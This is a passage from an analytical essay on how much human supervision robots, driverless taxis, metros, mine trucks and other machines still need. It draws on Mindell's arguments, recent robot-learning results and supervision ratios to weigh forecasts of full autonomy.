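2. The robot tries the task by itself. A person may take over to correct a mistake, and each attempt gets a label for success or failure.
3. A second model, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how much longer the robot will need to succeed.
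4. The system uses these predictions to score each action. If the prediction falls from 60 seconds to 50 during a movement that took 5, the movement saved 5 seconds. If it rises to 70, the robot probably made a mistake.
5. The control model trains on everything, good and bad, with a marker for the actions that helped. At work, it gets an instruction to produce that kind of action.

The company can repeat steps 2 to 5 as often as it likes. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

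People can also teach robots without touching the controls. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) had a person talk a robot through new jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, with instructions like "open the air fryer". They then trained a model on the recorded instructions so that it could instruct the robot automatically. On five tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as with the person. In effect, the person's role changed from teleoperation to something closer to remote assistance, which software then took over.

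The most direct evidence that robots in real workplaces come to need less help comes from Weave. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's own data to the early training of its model, interventions fell by 50% and missed grasps by 42%. This is encouraging, but it comes from a company's own test of two versions of a model. If every round of training halved the need for help, three rounds would reduce Weave's 8% to 1%. Later rounds may achieve less, because the remaining failures are rarer and more varied, and each new customer brings unfamiliar objects. A better test would follow the same fleet for a year while it took on new work.

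In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its training system to other companies. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the same loop for jobs from cooking to manufacturing: collect demonstrations, train, test, and use the failures to decide what data to collect next. One customer's robot learned to smooth the edges of metal parts after four days of this process. Robots can now learn a new job quickly, but people still have to teach them.

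### Tests in unfamiliar homes

A robot sold to the public has to work in rooms where its maker has collected no data. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. Across their experiments, the robots often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

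They also compared the model with ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators. Both folded shirts with a large two-armed robot that neither had used for this job. The model succeeded in 80% of its attempts and the people in 80.6%. The people would presumably have improved with practice, but the result suggests that a human operator is no longer always the better choice.

In September 2026, Figure reported results from the largest recent test in homes, which used its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes around San Francisco. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

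腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that the robot got no credit for finishing part of a task, so leaving one of 13 to 15 toys on the floor counted as failure. Any intervention by a person for safety also counted as failure, which implies that somebody was watching. The homes and objects were new, but the robot had trained for all three chores elsewhere. If each chore succeeds 56% of the time independently, a robot would finish all three only about 18% of the time.

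Helix 2.5 was first trained on Index, a collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. An otherwise identical model without this training scored only 9%. The comparison shows that the recordings help, but probably exaggerates how much, because the weaker model was trained from scratch, whereas Figure's previous model was built on one already trained on images and text.

The recordings also let people demonstrate tasks without operating a robot. Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores and plans to spend a billion dollars on this within a year, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026). Index reportedly gains 35 minutes of new material every second, which means about 2,100 people are recording at any given moment. The robot's independence still depends on their work.

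### Language models as robot controllers

Progress has been much faster since September 2026, partly because general language models have learned to control robots by writing code. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above every dedicated robot model. On five benchmarks, the best system now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% of the tasks three months earlier and 17% a year before that.

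On real robots, the best language model still completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. If progress continues at the pace since September, Playground expects the best model to complete nine in ten of these tasks in a year, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it expects about a quarter. The faster forecast rests on three months of data, and most of the gain came from two models released eight days apart. For now, a remote operator is much cheaper, since half an hour of work at $20 an hour costs $10.

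## Whether the record of other fields predicts the future of cars and robots

Playground's forecast for robots extrapolates a three-month trend. In 2015, Mindell predicted that cars would keep their drivers, based on decades of experience in other fields. Driverless taxis have since tested that prediction.

### The three myths and the "perfect 5"

*Our Robots, Ourselves* argues against three beliefs, which Mindell calls myths:

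- Linear progress: work passes from people on the spot to people at a distance, and finally to robots that need nobody.
- Replacement: machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell thinks automation more often makes a task more complex, and adds to people's work or moves it elsewhere.
- Full autonomy: robots can operate entirely on their own. Mindell thinks automation changes what people do but does not eliminate them.

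Mindell's case against the third belief cannot be proved wrong if every human influence counts. He writes that "only a rock is truly autonomous", and in Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017) he says that even the most autonomous systems have human intentions built into them, which is also true of a wristwatch. The claim becomes testable if it covers only the people involved while the machine is working, not its designers. By that standard, it is false for at least some simple machines, such as an Argo float, which works alone for days at a time.

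Mindell's alternative is the "perfect 5", named after the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer waits for human approval before acting, but Mindell uses the term more loosely. He told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted "different levels of autonomy at different moments", with a human operator in control.

Google's car had no place for such an operator, which Mindell considered a strategic mistake. He argued that Google had avoided the hard but probably solvable problem of sharing control with a driver, and had taken on problems that might have no solution. The car would have to identify every nearby object correctly, use perfectly up-to-date maps and never suffer a software fault. Mindell also told MIT News that people would be uncomfortable giving control to "a big, opaque corporation". He predicted that the fully driverless model would not be the most successful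 one, and expected such vehicles only in niche applications, such as theme parks, college campuses and military bases.

These statements mix a forecast that driverless cars would stay in niches with a recommendation that engineers use technology to involve people more deeply in the world. The recommendation could be good advice even if everyone ignored it. When IEEE Spectrum asked whether the future he wanted was also the one he expected, Mindell replied, "I'm hoping the likely future is the one I'm arguing for." He also said that people can choose what kind of progress they want, which weakens the forecast, because they could choose driverless cars. By 2017 he was more careful, telling Robohub that the history of technology "does not predict the future" but reveals patterns that may have a fundamental cause.

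### The Defense Science Board's report

Pentagon advisers had reached a similar view three years before Mindell's book. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) states that "there exist no fully autonomous systems" and compares machines with soldiers, who never act entirely on their own either. Mindell cites this line, so the two views are not independent. The comparison also implies a very narrow definition of full autonomy. A soldier can spend days out of contact and still be under orders, so by that standard a drone that chose its own targets for a week would count as supervised.

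The board advised dropping "levels of autonomy". Military planners had treated Sheridan's levels as successive milestones, so they focused on the computer rather than its work with the operator. Their designs left gaps that extra people had to fill. The board cites the Air Force's drone patrols as an example. Planners had expected about 20, but commanders then wanted 85 around the clock, which took far more people than the designers had allowed for.

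But the board also found that the forces were underusing proven automatic functions such as take-off and landing, route following and returning to base when the radio link fails. The Defense Science Board's later *Summer Study on Autonomy* said autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and urged the Pentagon to adopt it faster.

### Which fields had promised full autonomy

This history helps predict the future of cars and robots only if four claims are true: engineers promised full autonomy in the older fields, the best systems there kept people involved anyway, they did so because the work requires it and not because the machines were immature, and the same reason applies to cars and general-purpose robots.

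The evidence for the first claim is uneven. Early planners expected automatic Moon flights, and Mindell told Robohub that the Air Force's Predator was "originally envisioned as fully autonomous". In 2014, Air & Space Forces Magazine still described the Predator and Reaper as a "waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems". Ocean Infinity promised crewless ships for 2020 and is years late. There is less evidence of such a promise for Mars rovers, whose operators always meant to choose which rocks to study. In aviation, manufacturers have recently asked to fly with one pilot during cruise, which is a much smaller change than flying with none.

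A broken promise of full autonomy also shows only that the predicted date was wrong. Mindell's best reply compares Soviet and American spacecraft. He told IEEE Spectrum that Soviet spacecraft of the 1960s and 1970s were more automated mainly because their analogue technology was less advanced, while Apollo's digital computer made it possible to include the astronauts in controlling the craft. If he is right, better technology can lead to less automation. But Soviet engineers also preferred automatic control, and they kept it for the shuttle Buran, which had digital computers.

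Mindell counts 30 to 40 examples in his book and says people tempered the machine's autonomy in every one. He drew them mostly from extreme environments, where machines are expensive and few. The evidence from railways and mines is different.

### Driverless metros

Some metro trains carry hundreds of people without a driver. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), published by UITP, the international public transport association, covers lines whose trains can run with no staff aboard. These lines grew from 205 kilometres in 2000 to 2,279 kilometres at the end of 2023, when they made up 11% of the world's metro length. Sixty of the 202 cities with a metro had at least one such line, up from 13 in 2000.

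The growth in driverless metro length equalled about 10% of the growth in all metros between 2013 and 2020, and 32% between 2020 and 2023. Some of the later growth came from converting old lines, such as Line 4 in Paris, so the driverless share of new track was lower. Most new metro lines still have staff on every train, but driverless operation is clearly becoming more common.

Driverless metros are not fully autonomous, because people still do other jobs. Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, estimated from data on 23 lines that unattended trains could reduce staff by 30% to 70%. The remaining staff include controllers who monitor the trains from an operations centre and people who help passengers or deal with breakdowns. According to Community of Metros' *Research*, some metros put an attendant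 on every train even though the train does not need one, for example to help customers.

### Mine trucks

In 2008, Rio Tinto began trying driverless haul trucks, which can carry 300 tonnes of rock, in open-pit mines in Western Australia. By the time the BBC published *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, the company had more than 360 of them, about 84% of its fleet in the region. Controllers in Perth, some 1,500 kilometres away, each monitor about 25 trucks.

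The trucks use satellite positioning to follow set courses inside a gated zone. Any other vehicle that enters must carry equipment that reports its position, so the system can keep the trucks away from it. Lasers and radars detect other obstacles, and a truck stops when it finds one. The BBC's reporter saw a couple of trucks stop just because the road was rough.

At that ratio, about 14 controllers replace 360 drivers on each shift. Rio Tinto (2018) estimated that each driverless truck had worked about 700 more hours in 2017 than a conventional one, with costs about 15% lower. The company says nobody has lost a job, because it moved drivers to the control room, to other machines or to other mines. A union official told the BBC that such options will eventually run short. The mine still needs many people for other work. The site the BBC visited had around 400 people and just over 50 driverless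 trucks.

Chinese mines now account for most of the growth in autonomous haul trucks. Mining Technology reports that the worldwide total rose from 2,080 in July 2024 to 3,832 a year later. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 in July 2026, including some equipped to drive themselves that may not yet do so. China had 3,843 of these. By these figures, the rest of the world added only about 100 in the last year. The Chinese company CiDi reports one supervisor for roughly 100 trucks at some sites, though Pitts (2026) warns that this ratio depends on the mine's layout, traffic and communications.

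Remote supervision has familiar weaknesses in mining too. Robin Burgess-Limerick, who studies human factors in mining at the University of Queensland, told the BBC that controllers can have too much to do and that field staff have lost track of what the machines were doing, partly because of poor screen design. Some people also put themselves at risk because they trust the trucks to stop.

### Supervision ratios compared

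The table compares these trucks with machines from the other fields. The ratios count people on duty at one time, except where noted in the last column.

| Machine | People to machines | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper patrol | About 40 to 1 | Calculated from 170 people working in shifts |
| Jason, on a cable | 4 to 1 | Leaves out the scientists |
| Airliner | 2 to 1 | Long flights carry extra pilots who rest |
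| Sentry, without a cable | At least 1 to 1 | Leaves out the ship's crew |
| Home robot under teleoperation | 1 to 1 | Only while the operator steers |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | 1 to 2 | An early plan; the person also flies a fighter |
| Wing delivery drone | 1 to more than 20 | The number US regulators allowed |
| Rio Tinto haul truck | 1 to 25 | Leaves out staff at the mine |
| Ultra's packing robot | 1 to 27 at most | Calculated with the fan-out formula |
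| Waymo taxi | 1 to 43 | Leaves out cleaning and retrieval |
| CiDi haul truck | 1 to about 100 | The company's figure, for some sites |
| Argo float | None | Between surfacings |

Perseverance is left out because its large team is not all on duty at once. Every machine with a ratio of 1 to 20 or better can stop, or land close by, within a minute or two. Being able to stop is not enough by itself to reach that ratio, since Jason could also stop and still occupied four people.

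These cases weaken Mindell's first two claims more than his third. Metros and mine trucks did move from a driver aboard to supervision at a distance, which fits the linear progress he calls a "myth", though neither has become fully autonomous. Automation also removed most of the driving work instead of just moving it. His broader claim, that somebody remains "somewhere in the network" as MIT News puts it, holds for both.

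Mindell could fairly reply that he expected driverless vehicles in well-controlled places, and that metro tunnels and gated mines are well controlled. But that also means the important difference is how much people can control the surroundings. Machines get better at handling uncontrolled surroundings over time.

### Why people stayed

Missions to Mars and the Moon show that full autonomy has stayed rare at least partly because the machines were immature. Perseverance steers itself far more than earlier NASA rovers did, despite the same radio delay, because its computers are faster. Some recent Moon landers can avoid boulders that Apollo's computer could not detect. In both cases, people did less of the job as the machines improved, as the linear view predicts.

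Other causes have to do with the work itself. None of them explains every case.

| Cause | Cases it explains well | Cases it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Failures nobody foresaw | Airliners, Sentry, Starliner | Argo floats, which simply fail |
| Communication makes help cheap | Jason, Waymo, mine trucks | Airliners, whose pilots are aboard |
| Machines are costly and few | Sentry, Perseverance, Hubble | Small attack drones, taxis |
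| Only people can set the goals | Science missions, choice of targets | Metros, taxis on an ordinary ride |
| Somebody must be legally responsible | Airliners, weapons | Sentry, Perseverance |
| Operators protect their jobs or status | Crewed submersibles, Air Force drone pilots | Waymo's assistants |

Mindell doubts fully autonomous machines mainly because of unforeseen failures. He told IEEE Spectrum that full autonomy assumes engineers have completely understood the task and its surroundings before the trip begins, whereas people on the spot notice things that nobody predicted. The record supports this, but unforeseen failures matter much less when a machine can stop. A stuck truck, unlike an airliner in flight, can wait while a controller works out an unfamiliar problem.

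When there are few machines, automating a task can take more time than it saves. Suppose a fault takes an operator one minute a day to handle, and an engineer could remove it with 1,000 hours of programming. On a single vehicle, it would take 164 years to save that much time. On 4,000 vehicles, it would take 15 days. This is probably why automating the position correction that Sentry's operators type in by hand stayed on a wish list. A survey of one-off machines will therefore include a lot of human work that engineers could have automated.

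Operators' interests explain more than engineers like to admit, though these interests often concern remote work more than autonomy. *Countering singularity sensationalism*, Goldberg's review of Mindell's book and others, describes a school of oceanographers who insist on visiting the depths in person, although robots on cables are more agile and can stay longer. Mindell reports that geologists used to handling rocks often feel professionally threatened by remote exploration. Some military pilots refused to regard drone crews as real pilots, and Quional, in *Book Review*, recalls the mocking term "Nintendo Medal" for the crews' honours.

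The US Army's Gray Eagle landed automatically and the Air Force's similar Predator did not, which suggests that the difference came largely from the organisations. The Defense Science Board's finding about unused automatic landing supports this. The reasons people still choose the targets have much more to do with law and goals.

Legal responsibility requires less supervision than it seems to. Someone has to answer for a metro accident, but that can be the operating company, so nobody needs to sit in the cab. Setting goals requires even less supervision on routine jobs, because a taxi passenger only has to enter a destination. On a science mission or in an attack, however, the goal can change halfway through, so people need a way to change the machine's orders.

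Cheap communication may be the most lasting reason that full autonomy is rare. Mindell told MIT News that underwater vehicles "are more effective when they have even a little communication" with people. In a taxi fleet, if a driver or an assistant costs $20 an hour and one assistant covers 43 cars, remote help costs 47 cents per car each hour. Replacing drivers with assistants therefore saves about 98% of the labour cost of driving. Removing the assistants as well would save only the remaining 47 cents, and one badly stuck car could cost more than that. A company can therefore have a good reason to keep a few people on call long after its cars could mostly manage without them.

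### What is different about cars and general-purpose robots

Mindell's fourth claim is that cars share these causes, and they do share some. Road works, floods and police officers' gestures can create situations that software isn't prepared for, and someone is legally responsible for a crash. But cars differ from most of his examples in ways that favour automation.

Sentry's engineers learn from one vehicle's dives, whereas Waymo pools the experience of thousands of cars. Waymo can also send a correction to all of them, though a faulty update spreads just as fast.

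A car can also usually stop. If it can detect when its recognition is uncertain, it can slow down and request help from a person, as Waymo's cars do. This is a weaker requirement than the one Mindell described for Google's car, which was to recognise everything correctly. The approach fails when the car makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty, or when stopping is dangerous, which is probably why freeways have caused Waymo so much trouble with regulators.

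The third difference is the standard the machine has to beat. In 2015 Mindell asked IEEE Spectrum, "Who has demonstrated a fully autonomous car that is safer?" The question was reasonable because nobody had. In EconTalk's *David Mindell on Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), a podcast that Overcoming Bias quotes, he repeated that there was no evidence yet of lives saved but allowed that "there may well be". Waymo's injury figures now provide much of the missing evidence for city streets, although they come from a service that uses remote assistants.

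Car crashes are also common enough to show quickly whether automated driving is safer than human driving. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison, its fleet would have about 15 injury crashes a week. At its own rate it has about three, so a large difference becomes visible within months. Airliners crash far too rarely for such a quick test.

General-purpose robots share the first two advantages. Their makers can train one model on data from many robots, and a robot folding towels can stop at any point. But the human standard is much harder to beat, because an adult nearly always succeeds at folding a towel, while drivers crash often enough to leave room for improvement. Figure's robot still failed almost half the time in strangers' homes. Pooled experience also helps less there, because homes differ more than roads do. Mindell's history fits today's home robots better than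 it fits taxis because the robots are still bad at the work, a reason he does not stress.

### How the forecasts turned out

Supporters of driverless cars have a poor record of predicting when they would arrive. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that he expected them by 2017, according to Aventine. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, wanted to finish it by 2020 so that his two sons would never need a driving licence, as 99% Invisible's *Johnnycab (Automation Paradox, pt. 2)* recounts. MIT STS's *Related News from STS* notes that if Elon Musk and others had been right, commuters would have been reading or sleeping in driverless cars by 2018.

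Sceptics have been wrong as well. It was once common to dismiss the idea of driverless cars on the roads "in any form", according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from a later book that Mindell co-wrote. Mindell also helped write a more cautious forecast in *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, 2020). According to ITS Digest's *Widespread Autonomous Driving a Decade Away or More*, the forecast was that cars with no safety driver would take at least ten years to spread over large areas, and would do so region by region.

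Forecasts for railways and mines offer a comparison for cars and robots. International Railway Journal reported that UITP expected 2,200 kilometres of driverless metro by 2025. In its *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), UITP later forecast that the 2018 total of 1,026 kilometres would triple by 2023.

| Forecaster | Forecast or goal | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012 | Driverless cars by 2017 | Missed |
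| Urmson, 2015 | Google's car finished by 2020 | Waymo opened to the public in part of the Phoenix area that year |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Missed; paid rides began in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Musk, 2025 | Tesla's taxis available to half the US population by the end of the year | Missed |
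| Mindell, 2015 | Driverless vehicles only in niches | Wrong; Waymo alone serves 15 US cities |
| Mindell, 2015 | Google's model not the most successful | Depends on the measure |
| Leonard and colleagues, 2020 | At least ten years to cover large areas, region by region | Correct so far |
| UITP, earlier forecast | 2,200 km of driverless metro by 2025 | Reached by 2023 |
| UITP, 2020 | About 3,080 km by 2023 | Missed; 2,279 km |
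| Mining Technology, 2025 | Close to 5,000 autonomous haul trucks by the end of 2030 | Probably passed by July 2026 |

Musk's forecasts were the furthest off, and he kept making them. Brin and Urmson were wrong mainly about how quickly driverless cars would spread. A public service existed three years after Brin's date, but only in one metropolitan area.

Mindell's forecast about Google's model is harder to judge because he did not say how to measure success. Far more cars assist a driver than operate without one, so his preferred model still leads in numbers. Among services that carry passengers without a driver, Google's approach leads in the United States, and IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* lists three Chinese companies, Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai, that also ran large services in 2025. His niche forecast was wrong on either measure, because driverless cars operate in central San Francisco,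 which is very different from a college campus.

Waymo's remote assistants support Mindell's view that people move to other jobs in the system. But he objected to Google's car because it took human judgment out of the vehicle, and the assistants don't restore that judgment there.

### What better AI would change

Better AI should let machines handle more situations, including some that their designers never considered. Older software could handle only the faults that somebody had written a rule for. General models can interpret an unfamiliar scene or write new instructions, and Claude has already drafted a rover's route on Mars. The remaining failures will be rarer and probably stranger, and the supervisors who have to deal with them will have had less practice, as Bainbridge warned.

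A general model could also help expensive, one-off machines. Engineers once had to write most of an underwater vehicle's software for that vehicle alone, so they left many small jobs to people. Such a model spreads its development cost over millions of other users, which makes it worthwhile to automate a job that occurs once per dive. Losing the vehicle would still cost as much, so its owners would still want someone to watch it.

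As satellite links get cheaper and faster, remote supervision becomes possible in more places, so the number of machines with somebody on call may grow even as each machine needs less help. War is the main exception, because an enemy can jam the link.

Better AI can make failures in flight less likely, but an airliner will still need just as long to reach a runway, and any failure on the way will still have to be handled in the air. Better AI also does not settle who should choose a target in war or which rocks are worth collecting with a rover. Scientists may let a computer suggest the next rock, but they sent the rover in large part so that they could choose what to investigate.

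Better AI affects the legal and labor obstacles to full autonomy only indirectly. Good safety data can persuade a regulator to drop a requirement for a driver or a second pilot, but unions will probably resist harder as the threat to their members' jobs grows. Rio Tinto avoided much of that conflict by giving its drivers other work, which is easier for a mining company with a few hundred trucks than for a country where millions of people drive for a living.
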